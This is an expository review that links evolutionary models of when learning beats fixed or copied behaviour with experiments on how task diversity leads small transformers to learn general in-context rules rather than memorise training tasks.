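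Other features of the animals' world mattered more. Learning evolved less readily in animals that lived only 50 steps, because each lesson took up 2% of their lives. It also evolved less readily when only a narrow range of foods was nourishing. Choosing well was especially valuable in that case, but most of the foods an animal sampled were worthless, and it learned almost nothing from them about which foods were good.

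If this result holds more widely, it fits poorly with Potts's view that versatility built up over repeated upheavals. In these simulations, enough change kept learning in the population, but more change did not make the learners any better. However, every upheaval posed the same problem of finding the peak, so there was no selection for a more general kind of learning. The simulations also reveal little about how learning begins, because the researchers gave every animal 20 lessons for the first 10,000 generations before letting the number evolve. They did this because a random network gains nothing from lessons, so learning could have vanished before it became useful.

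Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, evolved self-copying computer programs that started with no behaviour except reproduction. Each program had to follow a trail of nutrients that signalled where to turn. Patterns that were stable across generations led to reflexes, while patterns that varied across generations but held for a while within each life led to learning, as Stephens's conclusion predicts. Learning needed both kinds of pattern because it evolved out of existing reflexes.

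Learning rarely evolved. Many lineages evolved other flexible ways of following a trail, and these worked well enough that learning added little. So a lineage can become good at handling varied conditions without becoming good at learning.

The archaeologist Matt Grove has simulated variability selection itself in models published from 2011 onwards. They support Potts to the extent that types that tolerate a broad range of conditions can replace narrower ones when the climate fluctuates strongly enough. But such tolerance need not involve a better brain, and the slow-change problem still applies to it. None of Kozielska and Weissing's runs had calm periods longer than 100 generations, which is less than an eighth of a rainfall cycle, and small changes at that pace were already too rare for learning to last.

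### Learners against copiers

Individual learning also competes with copying the previous generation. Like genetically fixed behaviour, copying saves the effort of finding things out, but the copied behaviour may be out of date when conditions change. Marcus Feldman, Kenichi Aoki and Jochen Kumm modelled this competition in 1996, and Aoki and Feldman review a slightly more general form of the model in *Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments* (2014).

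One gene determines whether an individual is a learner or a copier. Learners always find the right behaviour, but a fraction $c$ of them die from mistakes while learning. Copiers imitate a random member of the previous generation, which carries no risk in itself. The wrong behaviour lowers an individual's chance of survival by a fraction $s$, which is greater than $c$. Every $l$ generations the environment switches to a state nobody has seen before, so all existing behaviours become wrong.

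Now put a few copiers into a population of learners. In the generation after a switch they copy something out of date and survive at the rate $1-s$. In the other $l-1$ generations they copy learners who have the right behaviour, and pay nothing. Over a full cycle the copiers' numbers are multiplied by $1-s$ and the learners' by $(1-c)^l$. The learners therefore keep the copiers out when

$$(1-c)^l > 1-s$$

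If learning kills 5% each generation and the wrong behaviour kills 30% after a change, learning is favoured when the environment changes every six generations or fewer (150 years, at 25 years a generation), since $0.95^6$ is about 0.735, above the 0.7 that survive the wrong behaviour, and $0.95^7$ is about 0.698. If learning kills fewer, it can be favoured with longer gaps between changes, but not long enough to reach Potts's time scale. With a change every 420 generations and the same 30% penalty, learning would have to kill less than 0.09%.

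This inequality compares learners only with copiers, because the model includes no one with a genetically fixed behaviour. It therefore doesn't determine whether learning evolves in the first place. When changes are rarer than the inequality requires, numerical work suggests that learners and copiers coexist, because if everyone copied, nobody would discover the new behaviour after a switch. Slow change therefore favours a population that mostly copies but contains some learners, which is closer to the cultural niche than to a species of independent problem-solvers. As in the models that Boyd and colleagues cite, the copiers bring the population no benefit on average, a result known as Rogers' paradox after the anthropologist Alan Rogers.

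This result depends heavily on the assumption that each new state is unprecedented. Aoki and Feldman also analyse a world that alternates between two states, such as hot and cold, with one behaviour suited to each. After a switch, the behaviour that was wrong becomes right, and some copiers will still have it. A population made up entirely of copiers can then resist learners if $(1-c)^2 < 1-s$, which requires learning to reduce fitness by a fairly large amount. If learning reduces fitness by 20% and the wrong behaviour reduces it by 30%, the copiers' average fitness is about 0.84, against 0.80 for a population of learners. If the same lakes and droughts kept coming back, a population could in principle cope by keeping both ways of life, though probably not through hundreds of generations in which one of them was useless.

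### Can past environments prepare a lineage for new ones?

Potts's stronger claim is that surviving many past environments equips a lineage for settings it has never encountered. Some simulations suggest that selection can do something like this. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved small logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to detect whether exactly one of the first two inputs was on *and* exactly one of the last two was on. The other goal replaced "and" with "or". When the goal switched between these every 20 generations, the circuits evolved a separate part for each pair of inputs and a small part that combined the results, so a small change to the wiring was enough after a switch. Circuits that evolved towards a single goal usually lacked this division, and switching between goals that had no parts in common did not produce it either.

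Merav Parter, Kashtan and Alon took this further in 2008, using logic circuits and simulated RNA molecules. Populations that had evolved under goals built from a shared set of subgoals adapted quickly to new combinations of those subgoals, and to goals in which one subgoal was entirely new. So selection can prepare a lineage for something new without foresight, if the new thing is built partly from old pieces.

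However, each of these circuits computed a fixed function from birth and did not learn. The population adapted over several generations because mutations had become more likely to be useful. This is the genetic potential that Meyers and colleagues modelled. Potts's hypothesis requires individuals who can cope with a new setting within their own lives, and the simulations are only an analogy for that.

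In 2017 Kostas Kouvaris and colleagues used machine learning theory to explain such results. A learning system overfits when it captures the accidents of the cases it has seen and misses the regularity behind them, so it does well on old cases and badly on new ones. Kouvaris and colleagues argue that evolution can overfit too, by finding quick fixes for past environments that leave a lineage poorly adapted to later ones. In their simulations of how organisms develop, the conditions that reduce overfitting in machines also helped populations adapt to new environments. These included variation in the environment, noise and a pressure towards simpler development. The last is similar to the penalty on large weights that Varma and colleagues used, and it means a varied past isn't the only thing that can push evolution towards a general solution.

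Learning helps in a new environment only if that environment shares some structure with old ones. Mery's flies could handle apple and tomato because the rule was still to avoid whichever fruit had been bitter. If bitterness had marked the best place to lay eggs, faster learning would have led them to the wrong fruit sooner. Similarly, among the programs that Pontes and colleagues evolved, those that learned could revise what they had learned only if their ancestors had needed to.

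For hominins, the shared structure might have been quite abstract. Woodland, grassland and tundra have few foods in common, but in all of them animals leave tracks, sharp edges cut and fire spreads downwind. A hominin that relied on such regularities could use them in a habitat none of its ancestors had seen. Climate records show how much conditions varied, but very little about how much the successive environments had in common.

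## How many tasks does a small network need before it learns a general rule?

Researchers can choose how many tasks a neural network trains on and what those tasks have in common, but they have no such control over the environments hominins met. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that much of the later work builds on, reported in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on simple problems with the same structure. They varied the number of distinct problems and looked for the task diversity threshold, the number at which networks began to solve new ones.

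### Two ways to guess a line

Each training sequence contains up to 16 examples of one hidden linear rule. An example is a point $x$, made up of eight numbers, and a value $y$ that equals $w \cdot x$ plus a little random noise. The rule works like a line on a graph, but with eight slopes, $w$, instead of one. The network has to predict each value from its point and the examples before it.

A task here is one value of $w$. Before training, the researchers draw $M$ tasks at random from a bell curve centred on zero. Every training sequence uses one of these tasks, with new points and noise. After training, they test the network on the training tasks and on newly drawn ones.

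This setting is useful because mathematics gives the best possible answer to each test. A predictor that only ever has to deal with the $M$ training lines should compare the examples with every stored line, and average the lines according to how well they fit:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i}, \qquad p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w_i \cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

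Here $w_i$ is a stored line, $p_i$ is its weight and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise (0.25 in the experiment). A line that fits the examples poorly gets almost no weight. This is the memorising solution, or the stored list.

If the hidden line could be any line from the bell curve, the best answer is ridge regression:

$$\hat w = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

where $X$ holds the example points, $y$ holds their values and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the usual method of fitting a line by least squares, with a slight pull towards zero because small slopes are commoner than large ones. The formula contains no stored lines, so it works equally well on lines from training and on new ones. It is the general solution.

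An example in which each task has a single slope shows how they differ. Suppose the only training lines have slopes 0 and 2, and the network receives two noiseless examples, at $x=1$ and $x=2$.

| True slope | Example values | Stored list estimates | Ridge regression estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a training line) | 2 and 4 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 1.2 (a new line) | 1.2 and 2.4 | 2.00 | 1.14 |

On the new line, a slope of 2 misses the examples by 0.8 and 1.6, and a slope of 0 misses them by 1.2 and 2.4. The first formula therefore gives the slope of 2 about 3,000 times as much weight, so the estimated slope is practically 2. At $x=3$ the true value is 3.6, while ridge regression predicts 3.4 and the stored list predicts 6.0. Further examples would bring the ridge estimate closer to the true slope of 1.2, but they would shift more of the list's weight to the wrong stored line. When the hidden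 line is one of the training lines, though, the list gets it exactly right and ridge regression is slightly off.

A longer list does better on a new line because one of its entries is more likely to be close to it. But covering eight dimensions takes many lines. Even 32,768 lines, spread out in a regular grid, would include fewer than four different slopes along each dimension.

### What the network learned

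Raventós and colleagues trained their main network, which had eight layers, on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 lines, its errors closely matched those of the stored list, so it was nearly perfect on the training lines and poor on new ones. With more lines, its errors moved towards those of ridge regression, and it did much better than the stored list on new lines but somewhat worse on the training lines.

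To test whether the network just needed more training to finish storing the list, the researchers trained networks on two and four times as many sequences without adding any lines. With 1,024 to 16,384 lines, the extra training moved the networks away from ridge regression, as expected if it brought them closer to the stored list. But with 32,768 lines or more, it moved them closer to ridge regression, even though the stored list would have given a lower training loss. The threshold is therefore between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ lines. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same range.

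Below the threshold, more data without more variety made the networks worse at new tasks, but above it, training on old lines kept improving their performance on new ones.

Other tests make it hard to explain the result as a slightly blurred list of training lines. Raventós and colleagues built such a list by replacing each stored line with a cloud of similar lines, using the cloud size that worked best on new lines. The network still did better. They also tested lines halfway between two training lines. On these, a network trained on 32 lines did no better than the stored list. One trained on 1,024 lines did better than the list but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 lines matched ridge regression.

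The number of lines required also grows slowly with the number of dimensions. When the researchers raised the dimensions from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold doubled each time, from roughly $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ to $2^{16}$. The number of lines needed to cover the space with a list grows much faster. If four slopes per dimension were enough, a grid would take about 65,000 lines in 8 dimensions and more than four billion in 16.

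Changes to the network moved the threshold, so it is not a fixed property of the problem. Stronger weight decay lowered it but also made the predictions less accurate. The lower threshold fits Varma and colleagues' finding that, in clock arithmetic, storing more sums took larger weights. A smaller network with four layers had a threshold between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ lines. Making this network wider or deeper raised the threshold, but widening the eight-layer network made no difference.

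### Why training can favour a rule that fits worse

Storage alone is not obviously what sets the threshold, although the simplest explanation is that the network lacks space to store the list, which would explain why enlarging the small network raised its threshold. A list of 32,768 lines is only 262,144 numbers, and an eight-layer network of this design has about 1.6 million weights, though it also needs weights for comparing the examples with the lines. Widening the eight-layer network did not raise its threshold, as it should have if storage were the only constraint.

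Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested the capacity explanation on a simpler problem. They created a fixed set of items, each a random list of numbers with a plus or minus label. The network was shown 100 labelled items, then one of the same items without its label, and had to supply the label. It could either find the earlier copy and read off its label, which works for any item, or remember the label from training. The networks memorised the labels when the set had far fewer than 10,000 items, and learned to look for the copy when it had far more.

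Nguyen and Reddy found that the memorising part of the network could learn sets of up to 50,000 items if it had enough time, so lack of room does not explain why the network learned the copying rule instead. Memorising time grew roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. Learning to look for the copy took about the same time however many items there were. Once the network has memorised every label, there is hardly any error left from which to learn the copying rule, but with enough items it learns the rule before it finishes memorising.

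This explanation predicts that the threshold should rise with the number of items in each sequence, because longer sequences make the copying rule slower to learn. The threshold should grow as the length to the power 1.43, and Nguyen and Reddy measured 1.41. The theory also predicts that near the threshold, networks that differ only in their random starting weights will either learn the rule early or never learn it, with few cases in between. About 250 training runs near the threshold showed this split. These are good tests because the capacity explanation gives no reason to expect either result. Still, Nguyen and Reddy don't rule out that capacity matters for other networks and problems.

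Such a race can happen only if the general rule is learnable. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) calculates what learning it requires. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the input, and linear attention is a simplified version that mathematicians can analyse exactly. On the regression problem, linear attention multiplies each example's point by its value, adds up the results and passes the sum through a $d \times d$ table of learned numbers, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Training can set that table correctly only if it includes lines that point in every direction.

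Lu and colleagues found a sharp transition when the number of training lines, $k$, equals the number of dimensions. In the limit of long inputs, plenty of training data and no noise, the error on new lines exceeds the error on training lines by

$$1 - \frac{k}{d} \quad \text{if } k < d, \qquad 0 \quad \text{if } k > d$$

A model that always answered zero would have an error of 1. With 50 lines in 100 dimensions the gap is 0.5, and above 100 lines it disappears. To do as well, the stored list would need a number of lines that grows exponentially with $d$. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds the same transition when the training lines favour some directions over others, whichever lines the test uses.

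For eight dimensions, this theory suggests a threshold of about eight lines, compared with more than 16,000 in the original experiment. The difference is large because linear attention cannot carry out the stored-list calculation. In the simplified model, the threshold is the point where the general rule becomes learnable. In a full transformer, the general rule also has to compete with a stored list that fits the training data better.

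Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe this competition as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat a network's predictions as a mixture of the two ideal solutions, in which the share of the stored list is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, with

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

$N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the list's training loss is than the general rule's, and $\Delta C$ is a penalty for the list's extra complexity. Complexity is estimated by compressing the code and data that each solution needs and measuring the length of the result. If the list is complex and training has been short, $\eta$ is negative and the general rule dominates. Adding tasks makes the list longer, which raises $\Delta C$. It also shrinks $\Delta L$, because a long enough list gives nearly the same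 answers as the general rule.

The formula has three adjustable numbers, $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and one inside $\Delta C$. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these to some of their training runs, and the formula then predicted the networks' behaviour in other runs almost perfectly. This held for line-fitting, a labelling problem like Nguyen and Reddy's, and guessing the mix of balls in an urn. Wider networks memorised more, and the formula could match this with a smaller penalty for complexity.

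The fit is impressive, but the formula assumes that networks favour simple solutions, which is much of what needs explaining. It also assumes a fairly simple relation between a program's compressed length and how hard the program is for a transformer to implement, which Wurgaft and colleagues call a crucial limitation. The race between circuits may be one way a preference for simplicity arises, since a longer list takes longer to learn. If so, the two accounts are compatible.

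### Why the general rule can fade

In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning can appear during training and then disappear. The same thing happened in the small network that Raventós and colleagues trained. With fewer lines than the threshold, the network's predictions approached ridge regression early in training, then moved towards the stored list. The training time before this reversal grew roughly as the number of lines to the power 0.47, so four times as many lines roughly doubled it. The *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* reproduces this pattern mathematically. In the model, the error on new tasks eventually rises during training if there are few training tasks, and keeps falling if there are many.

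The trade-off formula explains the fading quite naturally. The penalty for complexity stays the same throughout training, while the evidence in favour of the better-fitting list builds up with every step. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the step at which the list takes over:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and that doubling the number of tasks doubles $\Delta C$ and halves $\Delta L$. The fraction becomes four times as large, and the general rule lasts 16 times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the rule's duration grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as the formula predicts, though their last two measurements deviated from the predicted curve.

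In Nguyen and Reddy's problem, the general rule fades for a different reason. Every sequence contains a copy of the item in question, so the copying rule already gives the right answer and a memorised label adds nothing. In their simplified model, the rule persists without weight decay. When weight decay applies to the part of the network that does the copying, training has to keep rebuilding that part's weights, and it does so only while they reduce the error. As the rest of the network slowly memorises the labels, the copying part has less error to correct, and its weights shrink until the rule is gone. Weight decay can therefore help a network reach the general rule, as it did for Raventós and colleagues, and can also remove the rule later, depending largely on which weights it penalises.

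Researchers disagree about whether a network ever keeps the general rule as training continues. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. They trained the small network for two million steps, four times as long as usual, and found no point at which it turned towards the stored list. Wurgaft and colleagues disagree, because in their urn problem even networks trained on many tasks moved slowly towards the list. If the time until the list replaces the rule grows faster than the number of tasks, a run four times as long could easily end before the change.

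Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile these results. Their network reads a sequence made from ten symbols, in which a hidden table sets the probability of each next symbol based on the current one. They vary the number of tables used in training. The general solution is to predict the next symbol from what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. The memorising solution is to identify the table that produced the sequence and use a stored copy of it, which needs fewer symbols for a good prediction.

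With fewer than about 94 tables, the network went straight from a crude first guess to memorising. With between about 94 and roughly 7,000, it learned the general rule first and later switched to memorising. Above roughly 7,000 tables, the general rule is expected to last indefinitely.

The lower threshold depends on learning speed. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit without altering what the network could compute. It rose tenfold when they sped up memorising by giving part of the network the identity of the table in use. The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognised table into predictions cut the upper threshold to a tenth of its value. So the speed explanation may be right about the lower threshold and the capacity explanation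 about the upper one.

The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation. A network that still applies the general rule when training stops might memorise later, so no finite run can show that the rule is permanent. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the rule lasted with fewer tables, and found that the time grew as $1/(7000-K)^2$, where $K$ is the number of tables. By this formula, the rule lasts 25 times as long with 6,300 tables as with 3,500. Another estimate, based on the share of tables the network had memorised, gave a limit of about 5,000.

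Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, asked the same question about a learner with no capacity limit. Each training document consists of words drawn at random from one of $D$ hidden topics, and each topic specifies how common each word is. For a document on an unknown topic, the best prediction comes from counting the words so far and adding one to each count. In a language of four words, if a document begins with three copies of one word and one of another, the more common word gets a probability of $(3+1)/(4+4)$, or one half, of coming next. This rule requires no knowledge of the training topics.

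The amount of text a network needs to learn the general counting rule doesn't depend on the number of topics. To learn the topics themselves, it must estimate one number for each word in each topic, which takes many more words of text than there are numbers to estimate. With 512 topics and a 32-word vocabulary, that is far more than 16,384 words of text. Doubling the number of topics would double the amount, so the stretch of training in which the counting rule dominates grows in proportion to the number of topics. Small transformers followed both predictions closely.

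Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general rule must eventually fade as the training text grows, unless something constrains the network's size or its training. In the experiment with tables, the network's limited capacity would be such a constraint. If capacity sets the limit in general, a bigger network should need more tasks before its general rule becomes permanent, which is consistent with the finding that wider networks memorise more. The number of tasks that makes the rule permanent in a small network would then not apply to a large one.

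### Is it really the number of tasks?

None of this explains why the simple solution that comes first should also be the right one for new tasks. Turnbull and Simon (2026) offer an answer for the regression problem in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They show that the stored-list formula can be written as a sum of increasingly complicated terms, much as a curve can be approximated by a straight line, then a parabola, and so on. The simplest term depends only on the average of the training lines. The next important term corrects this average using the examples in the input, and depends on how widely the training lines spread in each direction. Later terms depend on finer details of the set of lines, such as whether it is lopsided or contains unusually many extreme cases.

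Stopping the sum after the term for the spread gives approximately ridge regression. Learning systems tend to learn simple terms before complicated ones, so a network passes close to ridge regression on its way to memorising the stored list. Turnbull and Simon therefore describe the general solution as an underfitted version of the memorising one. They demonstrate this with kernel methods, which combine a fixed set of features and can't develop new ones as a transformer does. These methods went through the same phases, from the average line to an approximate general rule to memorising. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) also finds that training a kernel method on more tasks narrows the gap between its performance on old and new tasks, partly because it gets worse at the old ones.

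On this account, the number of lines matters mainly because a large random sample looks more like the bell curve it came from. A small set that happened to have the right average and spread, and no distinctive finer details, should work too. Turnbull and Simon tried an extreme case with only four lines in three dimensions. They gave the set an average of zero and an equal spread in every direction, which amounts to putting the lines at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A simple network trained on these four lines predicted new ones almost perfectly, and had still not memorised the four after a billion sequences. (Four lines in three dimensions is just above the minimum in the theory of linear attention.)

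They then trained 12-layer transformers on 256 lines in eight dimensions, far below the original threshold. All the sets had the same average and spread. Networks trained on an ordinary random set first came close to ridge regression, then memorised the lines. Adjusting the lines to remove 70% of one finer detail, a measure of how many extreme cases a set contains, delayed the memorising. With that detail removed completely, the network kept to the general rule throughout training.

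These results apply to straight-line problems with inputs drawn from a bell curve, and Turnbull and Simon don't claim to have shown the same for language. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide a body of text into tasks or count them. Even for straight-line problems, where tasks are easy to count, 256 can be enough or too few, depending on which ones are used.

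## Which kinds of variety in training data matter?

A set of training tasks can be large without being varied in a useful way. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 3,025 need no carrying. A pupil who practised all of these could get every one right by adding each column separately, but would then get 13 for 14 + 9. A few dozen sums that included some carrying would probably teach more.

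"Diversity" can mean the number of distinct items, how often each one recurs, whether an item always has the same role, or how different the tasks are from each other. Researchers have varied these separately and found that their effects differ, with one kind making the general solution harder to learn.

### Rare items that come back

In an early experiment, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used images of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*). A training sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then one more character, which the network had to label. Each character kept its label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label.

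Which of these solutions the network learned depended on two properties of the data: burstiness and a large number of characters that were each rare. Burstiness is the tendency of an item that has appeared once to appear again soon, as a name does in a news story. In the bursty sequences, the character the network had to label appeared three times among the eight. A second character also appeared three times, to stop the network from simply giving the most common label. In the other sequences, the researchers picked characters at random.

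Chan and colleagues tested in-context learning with characters the network had never seen, giving them new labels in every sequence so that the network could label them correctly only by using earlier examples in that sequence. They tested memory with familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence. Raising the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened memory. With 90% bursty sequences, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and rotating and mirroring the images to get 12,800 strengthened it. The network needed both burstiness and many characters to learn in context, because it has no earlier examples to use if items never recur within a sequence, and it can soon memorise all the items if there are only a few.

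The researchers were surprised that in-context learning also became stronger when they used all 20 drawings of each character instead of a single image. The varied drawings made characters harder to recognise, but this hindered memorising their labels more than looking back at earlier examples in the context.

Real language models can both memorise and look back at their context, and Chan and colleagues found one way for a network to keep both abilities. They made some characters much more common than others, with the frequency of the character ranked $x$ proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is 1, the ten most common of 12,800 characters make up about 29% of the data. At that setting, the network memorised those ten characters and looked back for new ones. When $\alpha$ was 0, it only looked back, and when $\alpha$ was above 1, it lost that ability. Word frequencies in natural languages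 also follow this pattern with $\alpha$ close to 1, though Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on how the network is trained.

People respond to the same property in a similar way. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, showed participants a ring of seven images and seven digits, with a copy of one of the images in the middle. The right digit was always three steps clockwise from that image, but nobody told them this. They could work out the rule from feedback or memorise a digit for each image. In the first experiment, the group that saw all images equally often got 86% right on new images and 7% on a memory test, where guessing gives about 10%. The group that saw the most skewed mix ($\alpha$ of 4) got 17% on new images and 97% on the memory test. This reversal occurred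 at around $\alpha = 1$ in both people and small transformers. Unlike the transformers, people learned better when the diverse examples came early in training.

### Swapping a symbol's role

Success on new items shows that a network has some method that works on them, but not what the method is. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, looked inside networks that they had trained on a small pattern task. Each prompt contains three words that follow one of two patterns, ABA or ABB, and then the first two words of a new triple. After "fox cup fox, pen hat" the right answer is "pen", and after "fox cup cup, pen hat" it is "hat". (The actual words were arbitrary tokens.)

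The third word reveals the pattern, because it repeats either the first word or the second. Li and Webb ran the network on 1,000 prompts of each pattern, built from the same words, and averaged the network's internal activity at the third word. Call these averages $\bar e_A$ and $\bar e_B$. Because the words were the same, the difference between the averages should represent only the role, A or B, that the third word plays. They then gave the network a new ABA prompt and changed its activity $z$ at the third word, in every layer at once:

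$$z \;\to\; z - \bar e_A + \bar e_B$$

The words stayed the same. If the network represents the role separately from the word, it should now answer as if the pattern were ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer changes with the swap, counting swaps in both directions.

| What Li and Webb varied | Least variety | Flip rate | Most variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
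| Size of vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that always keep one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The networks trained on 200 examples memorised them and failed on new prompts. The vocabulary result is more informative because Li and Webb used two million training prompts at every vocabulary size, so variety changed while quantity stayed the same. With 100 words, the networks answered new prompts correctly but still had a flip rate of only 5%. A network with a low flip rate can therefore have a method that works on new combinations of familiar words, without either memorising its answers or representing roles in a general way.

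One such method might arise if half of the words only ever serve as A and the other half only as B. The network can then learn which words belong to which half. If the third word is an A-word, the answer is the first word of the new triple. This works on the training prompts and on new prompts of the same kind, and all of these networks scored close to 100% on both. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that the former A-words served as B. Networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed this test if every word had kept one role in training, whereas networks with a much larger vocabulary passed. A likely reason is that the method relies on a list of A-words and B-words, which gets longer as the vocabulary grows.

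The comparison of two patterns with ten is confounded by length, because the two patterns were three words long and the ten were five words long (ABCBA, for example).

The role representation sometimes formed late. With vocabularies of 50 and 100 words, the flip rate rose sharply long after the network had learned to answer correctly. At 50 words, a 12-layer network's flip rate was still 0% when its accuracy reached 95%, and rose about 6.5 times as far into training. A two-layer network with less than a hundredth as many weights already had a flip rate of 96% at the same accuracy. Li and Webb attribute this to the small network being too small to learn the cruder method, so that it learned the general one directly.

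This is the reverse of the fading in the regression experiments. *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* derives simplified conditions on the data under which in-context learning appears and later disappears. The difference between the regression and pattern tasks probably depends on which method fits the training data better in the end. A stored list can fit the regression lines from training better than the general rule does, but the general rule already fits the pattern task perfectly.

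Li and Webb also argue that the data matter more than the type of network. A plain network without attention, which receives the whole prompt at once, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. Its flip rate fell in the same way when more words kept a single role, and its main disadvantage was that it took about twice as many training steps. This seems to conflict with the results of Chan and colleagues, whose recurrent networks (an older type that reads one item at a time) never got above chance on new characters. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also found no effective in-context learning in recurrent networks or in networks without attention. But in both of those experiments, networks could also succeed in training by memorising the labels, whereas Li and Webb's prompts combined words afresh each time. The type of network may affect which solution a network learns when several are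 available, even if it doesn't limit which ones the network could learn.

Li and Webb found similar effects in a second task, in which a network reads a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% when each word appeared only as a name or only as an attribute, a smaller drop than in the first task. All of these networks are small, and they reproduced only part of what researchers have found in large language models. Like those models, they had components that work out the pattern from the example, but they applied the pattern to new words differently. Li and Webb suspect that reproducing the rest would take more varied patterns.

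### How much variety breaks a shortcut

The list of A-words is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not outside it. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, calculated how much variety it takes to stop a network from relying on a shortcut. Their network reads random filler words, a trigger word, an answer word, more filler, and the trigger again. It then has to repeat the answer word.

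During training, the two stretches of filler are always the same length. If each is three words long, the trigger comes fourth, the answer fifth and the second trigger ninth. The network can therefore learn that when the trigger is at position 9, the answer is at position 5. It can also learn an induction head, which finds the earlier trigger and copies the word after it. Both methods always give the right answer in training, but only the induction head works when the two stretches differ in length.

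Kawata and colleagues show that in a one-layer transformer the outcome depends on a single number. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences whose filler has length $\ell$, then

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}$$

Each filler length strengthens a different link between positions (9 to 5, 11 to 6, and so on), but every length strengthens the same link between the trigger and the word after it. $R$ is the strongest position link relative to the total. It is 1 if the filler is always three words long, about 0.27 if the filler is equally likely to be any length from three to eight words, and about 0.20 if the range is 10 to 15 words. The network learns the induction head when $R$ is below a threshold. Otherwise, it uses positions and fails on some uneven sequences.

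Variety in the trigger words has the opposite effect. With several possible triggers, the model's practice at linking a trigger to the next word is divided among them, while the position links are as strong as before. The threshold for $R$ therefore falls in proportion to the number of triggers, and the general method becomes harder to learn.

The mix of lengths also matters more than the range. Suppose there are ten triggers and $R$ has to be at most one tenth. (The theory shows only that the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of triggers, so these figures are illustrative.) If all lengths are equally common, the training data need 12,367 different lengths when they start at 1, but only 17 when they start at 10. Ten lengths are enough if they run from 1 to 10 and each is used in proportion to its size, so that 10 comes up ten times as often as 1. Kawata and colleagues prove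 that, of the mixes that meet the threshold, this last one takes the least computation to process.

The proofs cover a very simplified network, trained with one large step on each of its two sets of weights. But three-layer transformers trained in the usual way also did better on uneven sequences as the range of filler lengths grew, though the transition was more gradual. In many of their mistakes, they copied the word at the position given by the shortcut.

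### The number of tasks and their spread

The regression experiments in the previous section drew all lines, old and new, from the same bell curve. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on only one region of the possible lines and tested them on the rest. Each task was a list of ten slopes of fixed overall size, which makes it a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained the network only on tasks within a certain angle of a chosen pole. On an ordinary globe, 90° from the north pole would cover the northern hemisphere, and 120° would reach 30° south.

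Every training sequence used a freshly drawn task, so the number of tasks was unlimited. Even so, networks trained on regions narrower than about 120° did well only on lines from their own region, and did worst when the region was narrow and the lines were far from it. Networks trained on wider regions did equally well everywhere, including at the south pole. With noisy data, the threshold was about 135°.

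This is partly less impressive than it sounds, because in ten dimensions a region with an angle of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere. But the change still came at about 120° in three dimensions, where such a region covers only 75%. Making the network shallower didn't change that angle either.

A predictor that made perfect use of the training region would never guess a line outside it, so a network can succeed at the south pole only if it falls short of that ideal. Specialising helps when there are few examples. Networks trained on narrow regions then beat the standard line-fitting method, as long as the line came from their region.

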